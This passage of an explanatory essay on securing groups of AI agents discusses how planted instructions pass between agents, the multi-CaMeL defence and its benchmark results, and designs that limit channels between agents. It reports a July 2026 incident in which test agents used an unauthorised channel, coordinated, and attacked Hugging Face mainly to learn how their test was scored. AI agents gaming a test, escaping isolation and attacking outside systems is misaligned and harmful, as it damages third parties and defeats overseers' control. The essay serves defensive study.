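1. If the agent gives instructions to another agent, it can include the text in an instruction.
2. If it only takes instructions, it can return the text to the agent above it, which can include the text in its next instruction.

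In either case, some user request will make an agent's plan depend on untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents can use one tool's result when they call another, which is a large part of what makes them useful. It shows that at least one request is vulnerable, but not that most are.

### Separating instructions from data between agents

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which work like the stored variables in the dual-LLM design. For example, the coordinator might supply a summary as a value and tell the mail assistant to send it to Ana. An instruction planted in the summary would then reach Ana only as text.

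The coordinator is a language model, so it might put the summary in the wrong part. Software outside the model therefore blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each value's labels when the value passes to another agent.

To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. Without attacks or CaMeL, five models completed an average of 71.0% of tasks as single agents and 71.7% as groups, so the division hardly affected performance. They then ran 949 attacks on each model's group under three kinds of protection.

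| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Going by the reported rates, about nine of 4,745 attacks got past the separately protected agents, all through boundary laundering. That small number may understate the risk, because the attacks came from a benchmark written for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The test also doesn't show whether groups are easier to attack than single agents, because the researchers compared the two only on tasks without attacks.

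Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On a second benchmark, with 112 professional tasks for groups of agents, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A firm that already accepts the loss from CaMeL therefore has little reason to leave the messages unprotected.

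Multi-CaMeL alone would not have stopped the leak of the €92 quote. It keeps agents from treating data as instructions, but the quote left the firm as data, in an ordinary e-mail that a buyer had asked for. Because the labels stay on the data as it passes between agents, the firm could add a rule that blocks confidential prices in outgoing mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to support such rules but tested it without any. Untrusted data can still affect which of several planned steps an agent takes.

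### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main channel was an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, which they used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days.

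The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

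METR could not establish several things that matter here:

- How much the coordination helped. The agents reached some milestones that one agent probably could not have reached, but they did not find the general way of cheating that they wanted, and some of the coordination may only have distracted them.
- Whether the records were complete and accurate. A small part of the activity was missing, and the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace.
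- Whether the analysis was right. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They could not rule out that those agents had made undetected errors or misled them.

The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. One researcher said that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain some of what happened, but METR did not investigate this.

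The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over whether the incident was the start of a machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure with badly isolated software. On either view, the incident is evidence that a shared service can turn many separate failures into one large one. It is weaker evidence that well-controlled agents can form an uncontrolled group, because the agents that joined the attack were also breaking the limits of their own tasks. The agents on the read-only retrieval task had likewise turned a resource, the public web, into a communication channel.

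### When dividing the work improves control

The firm may still be safer with several agents than if it went back to one assistant with every permission. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* argues that risk is highest when one agent has both the abilities needed for a task and those needed to cause harm. It proposes dividing work among components such as a planner, a retriever, a verifier and an executor, each with limits on its information, computing power, authority or available actions. Many kinds of harm require several of these resources at once, so no single component could cause them.

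The price leak supports this argument as well as the argument against groups. A single assistant that could both read quotes and write e-mails might have disclosed the €92 without anything passing through a folder. Because the work was divided, the information passed through a file that software could label, check or block. The firm lost that advantage only because it put no such controls on the folder.

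Dividing powers between assistants can also make attacks harder. Suppose a planted text misleads each of two assistants 1% of the time, and an attack needs to mislead both. If their failures are independent, the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. But if both assistants run on the same model, a text that misleads one will often mislead the other, and the rate could be close to one in 100. The firm should not count on the smaller figure unless it has tested the two assistants together.

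*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes guarding every such channel from outside. Each agent would have a separate program that intercepts all its messages and outside calls. The program can allow a message, remove parts of it, block it or refer it to a person. Contact is off by default. An agent can send data only with a permission that specifies the recipient, the type of data and the purpose, and the agents have no access to the system that issues these permissions.

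Fixed rules can stop the mail assistant from writing to an unknown address. As Tran and colleagues point out, these rules are less useful when an agent tells an approved recipient too much, as in the e-mail to Northgate. Their design sends cases that depend on context to a second, more flexible check, which may use a model and could make mistakes. They present the design as a starting point for research. For the firm, the most valuable part may be the default, under which a shared folder would connect no assistants until someone had decided which ones could use it, and for what.

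### Limiting the group or governing what it shares

A simpler way to limit the number of pairs is to cap the number of agents. Reducing a group from ten agents to five cuts the possible pairs from 45 to 10, and an inspector can count agents without understanding how they work.

Capping the number of agents might not reduce performance much either. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports an experiment in which accuracy peaked at 16 agents and a group of 128 did no better than far smaller ones. According to Martech Futurist's *Coordination has a ceiling, and adding agents does not raise it* (2026), each agent saw one fragment of a hidden flag, and the group had to identify the flag by communicating. Small groups gathered too little evidence, while large ones split into rival camps. The best size will differ for other tasks. The experiment also measured accuracy,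 not safety, so it provides no evidence that 16 agents are safe.

The main weakness of a cap is that two assistants were enough to leak the quote. A cap may even make such leaks more likely, because a firm limited to three assistants will probably give each more permissions, combining powers it had separated. A cap also requires a rule for counting agents that start temporary helpers, and the firm can't count the agents its suppliers use.

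The alternative is to govern the environment the agents share. Schumacher and Ossowski (2006) proposed building laws into the environment, as rules that respond to any action within it, instead of having special agents police the others. For agents from several organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common framework with agreed message formats, shared identity and reputation systems, and monitoring of the whole population. The firm and its suppliers could use such a framework to establish which company's agent had made an offer.

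This approach addresses the cause of the price leak, and multi-CaMeL provides some evidence that it can work, since it stopped the remaining attacks by changing how the agents exchanged information. There is less evidence for broader institutions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues for them but acknowledges that researchers still know little about how agents respond to institutional rules. The open internet is also a poor place to apply them, because it has no common rules for agents or way to settle their disputes, as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes.

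Rules for a shared environment also cover only the channels that someone has noticed. OpenAI had not meant its internal service to carry messages, so a rule about message formats would not have applied to it. A cap is useful if it limits how many agents share each service rather than how many exist. If the 1,200 agents had been split into 120 groups of ten, each with its own copy of the service, the service could have connected at most 5,400 pairs instead of 719,400. Some agents also communicated by other routes, so separate copies would not have isolated the groups completely.

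The firm should therefore start with the channels by giving each task its own folder and opening it only to the assistants that need it. Limiting the number of assistants per folder is a sensible second step, because it reduces the damage from a channel that nobody thought to guard.
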